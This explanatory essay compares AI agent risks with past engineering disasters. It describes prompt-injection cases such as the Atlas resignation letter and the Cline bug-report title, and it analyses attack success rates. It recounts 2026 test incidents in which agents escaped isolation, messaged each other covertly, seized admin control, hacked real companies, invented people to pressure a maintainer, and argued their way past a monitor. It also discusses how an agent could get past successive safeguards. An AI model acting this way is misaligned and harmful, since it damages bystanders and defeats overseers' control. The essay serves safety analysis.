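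The danger grew as developers gave models more to do. A chatbot that follows planted text may give a misleading answer, but an agent can forward private mail or run a program. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the agent in its Atlas web browser. Another AI model, which OpenAI had trained to invent attacks, planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks found this way to train a more resistant version of the agent.

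The companies were open about the problem as they released these products. In July 2025 Microsoft called prompt injection from outside material "an inherent risk" of modern language models. That October, in a post announcing agents for Windows, Microsoft (2025) warned that attackers could use planted text to steal data or install malware. OpenAI launched Atlas the same month, and Fortune (2025) reports that researchers soon manipulated its agent with a few words hidden in a Google document.

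In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem". In the same post, it expanded access to its browser agent from a limited preview to all Max subscribers. In December David C wrote that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated", and two weeks later OpenAI called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to online scams. In July 2026 Rescorla (2026) wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that still nobody knew how to secure AI agents completely.

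The companies that released the products therefore knew about this hazard and took it seriously enough to pay for defences. Before the Three Mile Island accident, by contrast, warnings had failed to get through.

### How often attacks succeed

The defences have improved. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. In November it ran a test in which a program tried and combined known techniques, making 100 attempts in each test environment. The newer safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.4%, from 7.6% with the older ones. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

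The most encouraging figures come from August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a second model checks each action before the agent takes it. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded, according to the results Willison quotes.

Attackers can succeed even at a low success rate if they make enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

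| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The columns count attacks, and most web pages and emails contain none. The success rates in these tests do not measure how often agents meet real attacks. An agent that met one attack a month would take 83 years to meet 1,000. At a company with 10,000 employees, each with an agent meeting attacks at that rate, the agents would together meet 1,000 in about three days.

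A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the method used earlier for the shuttle's 24 safe flights, 720 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 0.4% at the usual 95% standard. The 720 attempts also used only 72 different scenarios. If repeated attempts at one scenario tend to have the same result, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, which would be consistent with a rate as high as 4%.

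A new kind of attack may succeed much more often than those in the test. Later in August Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later acknowledged that this was not strictly prompt injection, because Rehberger had set a trap in the agent's surroundings and the model never followed a planted instruction, but the distinction probably matters little to a user whose computer has been compromised.

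An average success rate across many attacks can hide one that usually works. If 799 attacks in 800 never work and the other works 80% of the time, the average success rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the one that works has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries (1 − 0.2²). The attacker can also use it on everyone who runs the same agent, because all the copies share the same weakness, like the backups that flooded together at Fukushima Daiichi.

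Finding such an attack may be hard. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few written rules against following instructions in emails. Willison took these failures as a sign that the developers' training was working, though he still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

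### Rehberger's argument and Willison's worry

In December 2025 Rehberger argued in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, that AI companies were repeating NASA's mistake. Willison (2025) quotes him at length. Rehberger says that model output is unreliable, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let it trigger actions with serious consequences. Because this usually goes well, he argues, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and become less careful or drop human checks.

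This only partly describes the companies' published decisions. NASA's managers accepted more erosion because shuttles kept coming back. Anthropic had a better reason for opening its browser agent to more people, because it had attacked the agent thousands of times and found that fewer attacks worked. Anthropic had also published an attack success rate of 11.2% when it previewed the agent, so it is hard to say what standard the companies departed from.

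Rehberger's argument applies better to the people who supervise agents. OpenAI advises users to review an agent's requests for confirmation carefully. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic estimated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Most of the testers behaved like the Therac-25 operator in Tyler, who was used to harmless stops, although they may have been careless because they had little of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making a case for its product.

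Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans that month. It replaced a human check that was catching very little, though one could still call this dropping a human check, as Rehberger feared.

Experts get used to agents too. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, a blog essay, quotes Willison admitting that as coding agents become more reliable, he no longer reviews every line they write, even for important work. About a year earlier, he had said he would not keep any AI-written code that he couldn't explain to someone else. He was discussing code quality rather than attacks, but a reviewer who skips lines could miss either.

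Willison's own worry is that without a headline-grabbing case of prompt injection doing real economic harm, nobody will care. He predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026. In August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year. (The agents that reached real organisations during tests that summer were pursuing tasks their testers had set.)

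The history of SQL injection supports him, since websites improved only after years of losses. But AI developers have already trained their models to resist attacks and built new safeguards without waiting for a disaster. It is less certain whether they would make a product less useful to make it safer, because most of these improvements did not require that.

In one smaller incident, Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, designed to make AI assistants recommend those companies' products. A more serious incident involved Cline, which makes a coding agent and used an AI model to sort bug reports from the public. A researcher, Adnan Khan, found that anyone could plant instructions for the model in the title of a report. Willison writes that Cline failed to deal with Khan's warning promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of its software, which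 installed another AI assistant but did nothing worse. Cline's customers could see this as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did, which are the terms Tinsley and colleagues used for near misses.

### The case for accepting the risk

Engineers routinely release imperfect products, and a company that discloses a hazard and limits the damage may be making an ordinary judgement. Suppose an agent faces one attack a month, 0.1% of attacks succeed and each success costs the user $5,000. The expected loss is $60 a year (12 × 0.001 × $5,000), which many people would accept for an agent that saved them an hour a week. If each success instead exposed a hospital's records and cost $10 million, the expected loss would be $120,000 a year, and the hospital should probably not give the agent access to the records.

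Microsoft's July 2025 post describes how to limit the damage. Some defences, such as marking outside text or using a second model to look for attacks, are probabilistic and make attacks less likely to succeed. Others are deterministic and block a particular harm whatever the model does. For example, an agent without permission to open a file cannot leak it, and one that can only draft emails cannot send them. Microsoft says it designs its systems so that some injections can succeed without harming customers. The Therac-20's interlocks similarly prevented harm when its software mishandled a typing mistake.

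The blogger chasepd argues that most damaging prompt injections are ordinary security faults. If a car dealer's chatbot sells a car for $1, the mistake is that the dealer's sales system accepted the chatbot's price instead of looking it up. On this view, a competent programmer would have prevented the loss without making the model more reliable. This argument is persuasive for the car dealer, but chasepd concedes that coding agents and AI browsers are different, and advises readers not to use AI browsers at all.

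AI agents need their permissions to be useful. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. An agent that answers email needs all three. Removing one can prevent data theft even if the model is fooled, and in June 2026 OpenAI began offering a "Lockdown Mode" that restricts outgoing connections. OpenAI's head of security said it was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison inferred that the default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker.

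Limits on permissions can also fail. Following good practice, Cline had kept the passwords for publishing its software away from the model that read bug reports. But that model's workflow shared a store of temporary files with the publishing system, and an attacker could use those files to reach the passwords. The flaw fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. It was easier to fix than a flaw in a language model, because engineers can stop two systems from sharing files.

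The argument from disclosure is also weak because a user who reads the warning and turns on an agent accepts the risk only for herself. Her inbox also contains confidential messages from other people, who haven't accepted that risk. As with software written in C, some of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### Technology and the decision to deploy

Every agent built on a current language model has this weakness because of how the technology works, and no company could have avoided it through better management or closer attention to internal warnings. How much harm a successful attack can do depends on what developers and users allow the model to do. If a model with no access to private data or tools reads a planted instruction on a web page, the user gets a bad summary. If the same model has access to a mailbox and permission to send email, it could give away the user's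 correspondence.

Of the four explanations for why known hazards stay in place, a deliberate decision to accept the risk fits best here. The companies identified the hazard, measured it and released the agents because they judged them useful enough. Unlike the managers in the amoral calculator model, they told their customers about the danger. Whether their judgement was reasonable depends on the agent's permissions. It is easy to defend for an agent that works on copies of files in a sealed-off part of a computer with restricted internet access, but much harder to defend for one that has the user's passwords and can act without asking, especially if those are the default settings.

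## AI agents that reached real organisations during tests, 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing new models when their agents broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Both companies wrongly thought the agents were running on sealed-off computers with no internet access, where even an agent that can attack other computers should be fairly safe to run.

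The isolation failed for different reasons. In Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was on when the company thought it was off. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Staff at OpenAI had seen several signs of trouble in the weeks before, while nobody at Anthropic had noticed anything wrong with its tests, so the difference was not simply between carelessness at Anthropic and bad luck at OpenAI.

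### An internet connection that nobody checked

Developers run these tests to find out how much a new model could help a hacker. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, a tester invents a company, builds its network and hides some data, the "flag", for the model to break in and find. The tester switches off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the filters would hide what the model can do. That leaves the test's isolation as the main protection for real organisations.

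Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests built by Irregular, an outside firm. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. In one test, the invented company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

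Anthropic discovered the incidents only because OpenAI announced its own breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs. The two affected organisations it could contact had not noticed anything either. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. The connection had therefore been open in at least some tests for about half a year.

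Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 records, the chance of including even one of the six bad runs would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99^6). They would have needed to read about 11% for a 50% chance. Checking the connection before each test would have been much easier, because an open connection is there whether or not a model uses it. Anthropic lists this check among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

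It is less clear who was responsible for the check. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Axios that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). If so, one company had a reason to leave the connection on, the other believed it was off, and apparently nobody had to confirm that they agreed. This resembles the gap between Boeing and the FAA over MCAS.

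Irregular also says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. The firm does not blame the schedule for the mistake, but this schedule leaves little time to read logs.

### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error as well. Willison (2026) reports that Google later confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May.

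Four competing developers had thus relied on the same firm's checks. An outside tester is meant to provide an independent check on a developer's work, but because the four shared one, their tests were not independent of one another. A single mistake could affect them all, as one flood affected the backups at Fukushima Daiichi.

Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, whose invented company name belonged to a real company. Its staff normally check for such matches but missed this one because the website was obscure. That explains why several developers' models attacked the same site, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection was the more general fault.

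A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Babcock & Wilcox had not warned its customers in this way before Three Mile Island.

Irregular might have spotted the pattern before any single developer could, since it held results from all of them. It says the incidents were hard to find because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The tests also require a model to behave like a hacker, so ordinary security software raises an alarm at almost everything the model does. An alarm that goes off during normal work soon becomes uninformative, as the heat of the pipe below the relief valve did at Three Mile Island.

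### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that joined the exchange, about 700 of which went on to take part in the attack.

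The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that people at the company had seen parts of this behaviour well before July:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
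| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a software service they shared, which had crashed | Shut the service down, blocked the flaw, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, that someone had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored | Stopped the test, contacted Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

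Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" to the police without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert on 19 July, but it was about the agents' other activity inside OpenAI's own network.

Turner's theory fits this sequence better than it fits most of the earlier cases, because information was lost between one response and the next. The responders on 27 June knew that the agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the messages and their significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

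The repair of 5 July was also too narrow. Staff blocked the route the agents had used but did not change what had led the agents to look for one, and by just after midnight on 8 July they were on the internet again. AECL's redesign of one switch on the Therac-25 was too narrow in the same way.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hindsight makes some of these look clearer than they were. Someone on call on 27 June could reasonably have taken an agent probing a network for part of the hacking test. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse, because staff knew by then that agents had seized control of OpenAI's own equipment, which the test had not asked them to attack.

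OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. They may have thought the agents were harmless, or they may have hesitated to interrupt expensive work, but the published record does not show which.

### Tests with no honest solution

Impossible tasks were another known hazard. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might have no solution. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). The gap is large, although not every unsolved task is impossible, and agents spend longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to stray from them.

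The first trouble in May had begun the same way, on the 8th, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a training task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to break into the shared software service to get them. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents to upload it.

Anthropic had been worrying about defective training tasks, which can reward a model for cheating. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. This is the clearest sign of production pressure in either company's account. In April, before an accident forced it to act, Anthropic froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the training environments then in use. It suspects that the defects it missed still contributed to the incidents.

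### The UK institute's 122 runs

The models in Anthropic's tests had been given false information, but tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some evidence that they might still have behaved badly if they had known the truth. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack, according to OpenAI, but did not say how the agents could use the internet.

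AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

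Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, which were 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, which was 3% of its 35 runs. These rates are an unreliable basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others to use, and later agents found them. GPT-5.6 Sol used a password-like token that another company's agent had left.

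AISI detected the problem sooner than either developer. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the test.

AISI had also had a warning. In an earlier test that it had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. AISI says this set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The older models' record was a poor guide to Mythos 5, just as the shuttle's earlier flights were a poor guide to a launch at 31°F. The later test began four days after OpenAI's public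 announcement and two days after Anthropic had suspended its own cyber tests, though Anthropic had not yet told anyone why.

### Ordinary lapses or a new problem?

On one reading, the developers skipped basic precautions. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called "misconfigurations" unacceptable "when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The companies' own admissions support this reading. Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". In April it began a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside firms.

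The companies already used some of the missing precautions elsewhere. OpenAI had software that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on agents that helped its staff write code. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because it comes from the company that missed the attack, and OpenAI improved the software after learning what to look for. Boeing, similarly, had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the aircraft but did not connect it to MCAS.

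The other reading is that precautions matter less when an AI agent is searching for a way around them. OpenAI's agents found a new route within about a day, whereas a stuck valve doesn't move after someone closes the block valve behind it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but that this may stop being true as models improve.

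The first reading seems stronger for these cases, because the measures likely to have prevented them did not require anyone to understand how the agents reasoned. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The attack on Hugging Face came from runs that began after OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, so not restarting them would very probably have prevented it, however ingenious the agents were.

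But Anthropic has since had to move its explanation towards the second reading. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model behaviour, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims based on what a model wrote. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident, making it clearer each time that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

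In its July account, Anthropic had also found grounds for "cautious optimism" because the research model stopped by itself. When researchers reran that incident from different points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance. Anthropic may have mistaken a lucky escape for a success, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, but it reran the incident to check, which NASA could not easily do with a shuttle flight.

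### Pauses and new rules

All the organisations changed their practices within weeks. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and using the research model that had led the attack. Anthropic suspended outside testing of unreleased models' hacking abilities and also paused the riskier parts of training for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this work under new rules.

Several of the rules address what went wrong. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the internet off by default, check that it is off before every evaluation, monitor runs live and confirm that each task has a solution. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that might be false. Irregular says it will recheck company names before each run. Internet access used to be the default at AISI, but staff must now justify it each time.

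OpenAI's most important change is that staff are now expected to pause work after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. These alerts go to staff at any hour. The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new procedure would treat the same uncertainty as a reason to stop.

NASA had a rule like this before the Challenger disaster, and managers waived it six times. OpenAI's version could weaken similarly if most alerts are false, because people would have half an hour to judge the next one and a strong incentive to dismiss it. Reviewers at Anthropic have already made this kind of mistake. They dismissed some automated warnings about defective training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

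Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They caught the company's other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, in which the model had argued that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted the argument. Anthropic's live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

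Outside scrutiny has mostly been voluntary. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and AISI plans a similar review. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such cases to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search training data.

Its inquiry at OpenAI fell short of that. The three investigators spent six days on the premises. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important removal. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators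 also acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

They studied the agents' behaviour and read the agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 records. They were not asked to find out why the staff on call on 27 June let the test continue.

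## Does AI add new kinds of risk?

The breaches of 2026 had ordinary causes, such as an internet connection that nobody checked, but they also involved software that searched for ways around its restrictions. People who write about AI accidents disagree about which of these matters more. Some think AI fits the existing theory of accidents, and others think it makes the pattern behind Challenger and the 737 MAX worse. A third group thinks AI creates new kinds of hazard.

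### The case that AI is not exceptional

Kroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat AI as "a completely novel or alien technology" that needs its own theory of safety. They describe six lessons from earlier disasters that they say AI developers have not learned:

| Unlearned lesson | Earlier example | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | New financial products hid risk before the 2008 crisis | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
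| Incentives favour growth and speed | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent rushing uses up safety margins | The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety work from an overhaul | Companies describe their work as a race |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Lawyers and publicists handle findings about harm |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | A faulty update to security software stopped computers worldwide in 2024 | Developers rely on filters and second models |
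| Designers pass responsibility to users | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian | The person "in the loop" takes the blame |

Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test had shown that rising interest rates could damage the bank. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. NASA had similarly stopped expecting O-rings to be undamaged and instead set a limit on how much damage was acceptable.

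The Uber crash is good evidence that accidents involving AI can have familiar causes. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 reports and other documents on the crash. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when at 39 mph it would have been nearly 100 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the record of her movement it needed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but engineers had added a one-second delay before it could respond, to reduce false alarms.

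Unstable classification is a common weakness of AI, but people had chosen the rules that made it so dangerous. People at Uber also knew that pedestrians cross outside marked crossings. Its drivers met them regularly and the company trained them to look out for such pedestrians, yet its software was not designed to predict where one was heading. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It had no formal safety plan, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

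Kroll and colleagues also point to large websites, which stay available although their software changes constantly. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time, for example, may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, new features have to wait. Managers can override the rule, but the process is deliberately awkward. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that error budgets work partly because the company loses money when its website goes down. A developer may have less reason to set a strict budget for harm to strangers.

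Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to economics and policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity as one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

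Narayanan and Kapoor treat races to cut corners on safety as an old problem. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all cut corners in this way because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. The races ended when regulators made companies bear that cost. They also note that Waymo, the cautious one among four developers of self-driving cars, now leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are weak evidence, and Waymo also had a long head start and Google's money.

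They accept that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to trace harm back to a particular product. They also exclude military AI from their argument. Harm from AI agents could be traceable, as it is with cars, or hard to trace, as it is with social media. Hugging Face noticed in July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI got in touch.

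### The same pattern, only stronger

Barkett and colleagues agree that AI developers are repeating an old pattern, but think the developers' situation is worse than NASA's or Boeing's. They look for four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that each mechanism stood out in a different earlier disaster, while AI companies have all four at once. This exaggerates the contrast, because Vaughan already found the first three together at NASA.

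Their point about standards is more persuasive. NASA had a written requirement that the joint be fail-safe, so it had to sign a waiver when the joint no longer met it. AI developers have no mature standard of this kind, and whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. A company can therefore accept more risk without anyone recording a departure from the rules. This also makes the theory harder to apply, since observers cannot easily identify a deviation without an agreed norm.

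Self-assessment makes the problem worse. A developer typically writes its own safety policy, tests its models against that policy and decides whether they pass. Boeing's employees certified designs on the regulator's behalf, but the regulator had written the rules. Barkett and colleagues add that the expertise needed to judge the newest models comes from building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year.

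Developers do not always assess themselves leniently. Anthropic looked for incidents that the affected companies had not noticed and published them. It later reran those incidents and withdrew its own reassuring explanation of how its models had behaved. But Anthropic chose what to rerun and publish, and a less candid developer could have chosen differently.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that accidents happen even without competitive pressure, citing Challenger, Chernobyl and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people. Nuclear reactors still have accidents even though their physics is well understood and their parts are heavily tested. The paper argues that AI should worry us more because it has neither advantage.

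Two of these examples show that governments can also set unrealistic deadlines, even without much competition. The space race had largely faded by 1986, but NASA was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule. At Chernobyl, according to Kroll and colleagues, the operators ran a safety test many hours late because nearby factories needed the power to meet their quarterly quotas. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that countries might develop advanced AI together in a single public project. This would reduce competition, but the people running the project could still have a launch date to meet.

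In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's grid as complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, which would move AI into the same corner of the grid as nuclear plants. They also added two properties to Perrow's: AI is widely available, whereas few people can build a reactor, and it is incomplete, because it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

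AI systems quickly became coupled. Developers have since given models control of software tools and had them supervise one another, and by July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages. Bianchi and colleagues suggested keeping the coupling loose by making users confirm important actions. This may not help much, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did not refuse a clearly dangerous command.

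Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. An air traffic control centre can reasonably aim for this because it can train its staff for years. But AI is so widely available that many of the organisations using it will not have the staff or the time to do the same.

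### The case for new kinds of risk

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that AI poses new dangers. They argue that developers grow AI models through training instead of building them part by part, so nobody can choose a model's goals precisely. They warn that a model far more capable than people could harm humanity by pursuing the wrong goals, and that nobody would get a second chance to set them correctly. They draw on precedents, including reactors, space probes and computer security, but think AI combines the difficulties of all three.

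The AI Futures Project is a Californian research group whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI because he thought it was taking unacceptable risks, according to Prospect. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to install AI tools that predict sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital's safety review can't catch mistakes in a tool that doctors have started using on their own phones.

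A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the choice of comparison. It argues that impacts that arrive gradually may still differ in kind from earlier ones, and that if we always assume the next change will be no greater than those before it, we will miss one that is greater. This shows that precedent alone cannot rule out a new kind of risk, but not that AI poses one, so we still have to examine the particular risks that people claim are new.

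### Behaviour that nobody specified

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. Training an AI model instead adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody decides what each number should do. Investigators traced one Therac-25 fault to code that cleared a flag too early, but a harmful behaviour in a language model has no such line of code behind it.

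*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an accident at OpenAI that shows how AI can fail differently from most other software. Researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when somebody reversed the sign of the reward during a code clean-up. Overnight, the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A mistake like this usually spoils a program's result, but here the training still worked and taught the model to do the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

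Kroll and colleagues reply that engineers have always had to deal with surprising behaviour. On one shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, so the control modules read the sensors differently. Aircraft designers also rely on metals whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, as the torn fuselage of Flight 243 showed. An AI model may therefore be more like a new alloy than a new program. Engineers can still use a material they do not fully understand if they test it widely and limit the load it bears.

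AI systems are harder to repair, though. Once NASA knew how the booster joint had failed, engineers could redesign it and inspect the result. Developers can train a model against bad behaviour, but the training may only reduce it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did better than Mythos 5 but still took severely harmful actions in many runs.

### A component that searches for gaps

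Traditional risk calculations assume that failures, such as a worn seal, are not deliberately aimed at a system's weakest point. If two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and an accident happens only when both fail at once, it should happen about once in 10,000 occasions.

An agent that is trying to get out can get past two safeguards one at a time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the agent needs about 100 attempts on average to pass the first. If it can stay there and start on the second, it needs about 100 more. Unless somebody notices and resets the safeguards, it gets past both after about 200 attempts, compared with about 10,000 if both had to fail on the same attempt.

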